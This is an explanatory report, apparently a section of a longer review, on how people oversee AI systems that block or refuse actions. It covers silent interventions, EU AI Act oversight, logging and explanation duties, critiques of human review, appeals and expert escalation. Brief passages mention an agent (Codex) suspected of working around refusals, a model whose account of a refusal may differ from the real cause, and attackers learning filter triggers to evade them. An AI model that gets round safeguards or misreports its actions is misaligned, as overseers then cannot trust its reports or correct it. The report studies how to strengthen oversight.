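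The experiment used planted errors rather than interventions, but an intervention can be silent in the same way. Suppose a reviewing model stops an agent from attaching a spreadsheet to a report, and the agent pastes in a few totals instead. The report looks finished, so if the reader needs more than the totals, the user has to notice the gap without any sign that something was blocked. Participants in the experiment fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, even though they knew some programming and had the requirements in front of them.

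A visible notice would at least show whether the system had intervened. To help the user judge the result, it would also have to identify the blocked action and what the agent did instead, much as the comment on a failed check identified the problem. Showing a notice for every block as it happens would bring back the interruptions that automatic review is meant to remove. A list attached to the finished work would interrupt less, and 57.9% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions wanted a lasting record of what their agent had done. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also gives weak evidence for putting the notice beside the affected work, because the effect of a warning shown two tasks earlier may have worn off by the time the user needs it.

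## What human oversight requires of the person and the system

Suppose the email assistant at a small firm stops a message containing the firm's bank details. The employee who wrote the message wants it sent, and the office manager has to decide whether to release it. If money goes missing a month later, an investigator will try to find out what the assistant did and why. A notice that helps one of these people may be useless to the others.

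### Users, supervisors and investigators

Each role requires answers to different questions about the intervention:

| Question | User deciding what to do next | Supervisor who may override | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system intervene? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which part of it? | Yes | Only if it helps in judging the stop | Yes |
| What triggered that part? | Enough to correct the request | Enough to check it against the facts | Yes, in detail |
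| Was the intervention right? | Only if the user can also release the note | Yes | Yes, with hindsight |

The employee needs to know which component caused the stop because the next step depends on it, but doesn't need to know whether the stop was right, as long as the manager decides that.

The manager may be able to settle that with one phone call to the accountant, without learning which component stopped the note. Judging the filter as a whole is harder because a successful stop removes the evidence that it was needed. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how a supervisor could recover some of that evidence. When an AI system warns that a pump will soon fail, an operator with a spare ready can ignore the warning and see how long the pump lasts. The operator can also raise the warning threshold and check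 whether the system would still have caught past failures. An office manager could safely try a new threshold on last month's emails, but shouldn't release a suspicious note just to see what happens.

Investigators have more time, but they depend on what other people and programs recorded. The 737 MAX crew who landed safely worked out what to do but left the decisive step out of their report, so its readers couldn't learn what had worked.

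At home, one person usually has all three roles, with no training and no record beyond the notice on the screen.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its human oversight duties only to systems it classes as high-risk. These are mostly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work.

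Article 14 concerns design. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
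- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The list is written for a supervisor who may have to stop a machine from acting, so it fits awkwardly when the machine does the stopping. A stop button doesn't help someone whose email the system has already blocked. The power to reverse an output probably does cover releasing the email, since the Act includes decisions among a system's outputs. But Article 14 does not expressly require the system to identify which component caused a particular stop.

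The duty to be aware of automation bias is also modest, because awareness doesn't remove the bias. An overseer who hears that people trust machines too much may reject more of the system's decisions, correct or not, which changes their response bias (c) without improving their discrimination (d').

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person would accept 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 16% would get past both. But two people looking at the same convincing false match may well make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

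Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any of its logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. The article sets no test for overseers to pass and no minimum time per case. Article 4, which applies to AI systems generally, requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under a 2026 amendment they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

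Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation. For example, someone refused a loan on the basis of an AI credit score can ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

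This kind of explanation could identify the system's part in the decision and perhaps what triggered it, but it needn't establish whether the decision was right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The research programme AlgoSoc doubts that Article 86 will have much practical effect, because the article covers only high-risk systems and a similar right already exists in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

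### When the duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. The dates are now:

| Duty | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: design for oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26: competent overseers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86: explanations of decisions | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

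The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments do not change other application dates. Article 86 has therefore applied since August.

It is less clear how much anyone can use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. Another provision exempts most systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court may have to decide what Article 86 means before December 2027.

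### Chatbots, consumer agents and cars

Most chatbots and personal assistants seem to fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate legal category, and that the high-risk requirements apply to an agent only if it is classed as high-risk. Under transparency rules that have applied more widely since August 2026, chatbots should tell people that they are not talking to a human, but this doesn't help someone find out why a chatbot refused.

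The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. Read literally, this could bring a general chatbot under Article 14 because of how its provider markets it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published this version for comment.

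An agent can also fall into the high-risk class because of what a business builds with it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organization that creates an agent to sift CVs. Having a person review the results doesn't take such a system out of the class.

Even a high-risk classification would give less protection to someone using an assistant at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so Article 26 doesn't require home users to have competence, training or support. Article 86 doesn't obviously help either when an assistant blocks its own user's email, because no separate deployer has made a decision about the user.

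Cars and aircraft are largely outside the Act too. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to them directly, though the EU plans to add comparable requirements to the laws that cover them. Other laws may fill some of the gaps for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the GDPR and the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers must follow alongside the AI Act.

### False assurance

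Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence doesn't support the assumption behind all of this, that people can oversee an AI system if the law gives them the means. People often fail to catch an algorithm's errors, so requiring oversight gives a false sense of security. It can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person has the last word. When something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame for a tool that an agency chose and a company built.

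Permission prompts also make it possible to blame the user. Most of Anthropic's testers did not refuse the planted dangerous command. With a real agent, the log would show that the user had approved it.

Green wrote about government, where overseers are employees whom an agency can train and supervise. The objection seems stronger for home users, who get neither training nor supervision. But home users sometimes know more about the case than any official would. The email user, for example, knows or can find out whether the accountant has changed firms.

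The reply to Green is that oversight fails when people lack training, time, authority or evidence, and that institutions can supply all four. An example in Green's own article supports this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screening reports of child abuse and neglect caught many of the errors made by a tool that scored each family's risk. They could consider what the caller had reported as well as the score. Green also discusses ways to strengthen oversight, such as training, recording a judgement before seeing the algorithm's, and requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override.

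Experiments most strongly support the part of this reply about giving people evidence and time to check it. Students in the simulated chemical plant handled alarms well, even when most were false, once they could check them quickly. People judging an agent's requests also did better when the prompt showed them what the agent had done. Training in the subject is a weaker safeguard, since persuasive explanations still misled the medical students in Wuhan.

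Overseers need the authority to override the system, since without it they can only watch, but authority doesn't help them spot mistakes. Requiring written reasons and approval only for overrides could backfire, because it makes agreeing with the system easier and so encourages the bias that overseers are meant to watch for under Article 14. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements would reduce the difference in effort.

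Green's objection therefore holds against oversight that consists of a person and an approval button, but is weaker when the overseer has independent facts and few enough cases to consider each one. Herrmann argues that if users have to intervene repeatedly, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system.

Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Companies could do the same for consumer agents by planting harmful actions and mistaken blocks, then measuring how ordinary users respond to each. Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands and measured how paid testers responded, but it did not test mistaken blocks.

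### Naming the component that acted

Herrmann argues that people need to know which part of a system caused a problem. If a self-parking car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver should know whether the car can't handle that situation or has a fault, such as a dirty camera. The driver can clean a camera, but if the car was never built to recognize such ground, the driver has to take over every time.

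Labelling remains a proposal for refusals and blocks. The xSRL experiment labelled an agent's actions as task or safety decisions, but it added risk estimates at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the labels caused the small benefit. A label would be more useful if it also stated the trigger and a next step, for example "Mail filter: account number found. Remove it or ask your manager to release the note."

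Companies have a reason to withhold some of this, because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a filter can use that to get past it. They could name the component responsible in every case and keep its exact threshold secret.

### A record the model does not write

A model's account of a refusal may differ from the actual cause, so an investigator needs a record from another source. The program that runs the agent could create one whenever a component acts, before the model writes anything to the user. For the blocked note, the record would include the time, the action attempted, the component and rule that stopped it, anyone who approved or denied it, and what the agent did next. Such a record could have settled whether Codex worked around several refusals, as the programmer suspected.

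Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified each match. But neither Article 12 nor Article 26 gives a blocked user the right to read the log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many failures arise in the handover between person and machine. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when a person checks the system, and who makes the final decision. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information.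 It does not test whether the added records help investigators find the cause of a failure more often.

A full log would be too long for most users. A shorter version might help, but it could also give users false confidence, as the redesigned record of an agent's steps did when people missed an error.

### Appeals

An appeal lets the user add something the system didn't know, such as the accountant's new address. It can also show the company some of its filter's mistakes. If the filter makes about 100 mistaken stops in 10,000 actions and users successfully appeal against 30 of them, the company learns of only those 30. Users don't appeal against blocks they haven't noticed, so the count would leave out silent blocks.

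The reviewer can also fail. Green is sceptical of human review after an algorithm has decided, and says reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Reviewers who see the system's verdict first may defer to it. Companies could hide the verdict until the reviewer has made a judgement, but experiments have had mixed results on whether judging first reduces overreliance.

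When Codex offers a retry after a denial, the automatic reviewer decides again, so the retry is closer to a repeated request than to an independent appeal.

### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Expert review requires many people at scale. The example filter stops about 119 of every 10,000 actions. If an expert needs three minutes to review each one, a company whose users request a million actions a day would need nearly 600 hours of review daily, or about 75 people working eight-hour days. Sending experts only a tenth of the stops would reduce that to seven or eight people.

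The system then needs a way to choose which tenth of the cases experts review. If the filter sends only its lowest-confidence cases, experts will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A company could add a random sample of the high-confidence stops, which would also let it estimate how often they are wrong. This is also a proposal, and it would expose private messages to strangers unless users could choose whether to send them.

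Experts also lack some of what the user knows. A security specialist can see that someone registered the accountant's supposed domain last week, but can't tell whether the accountant has just moved to a new firm. The specialist could send the user the registration date and suggest calling the accountant on a number the user already has.
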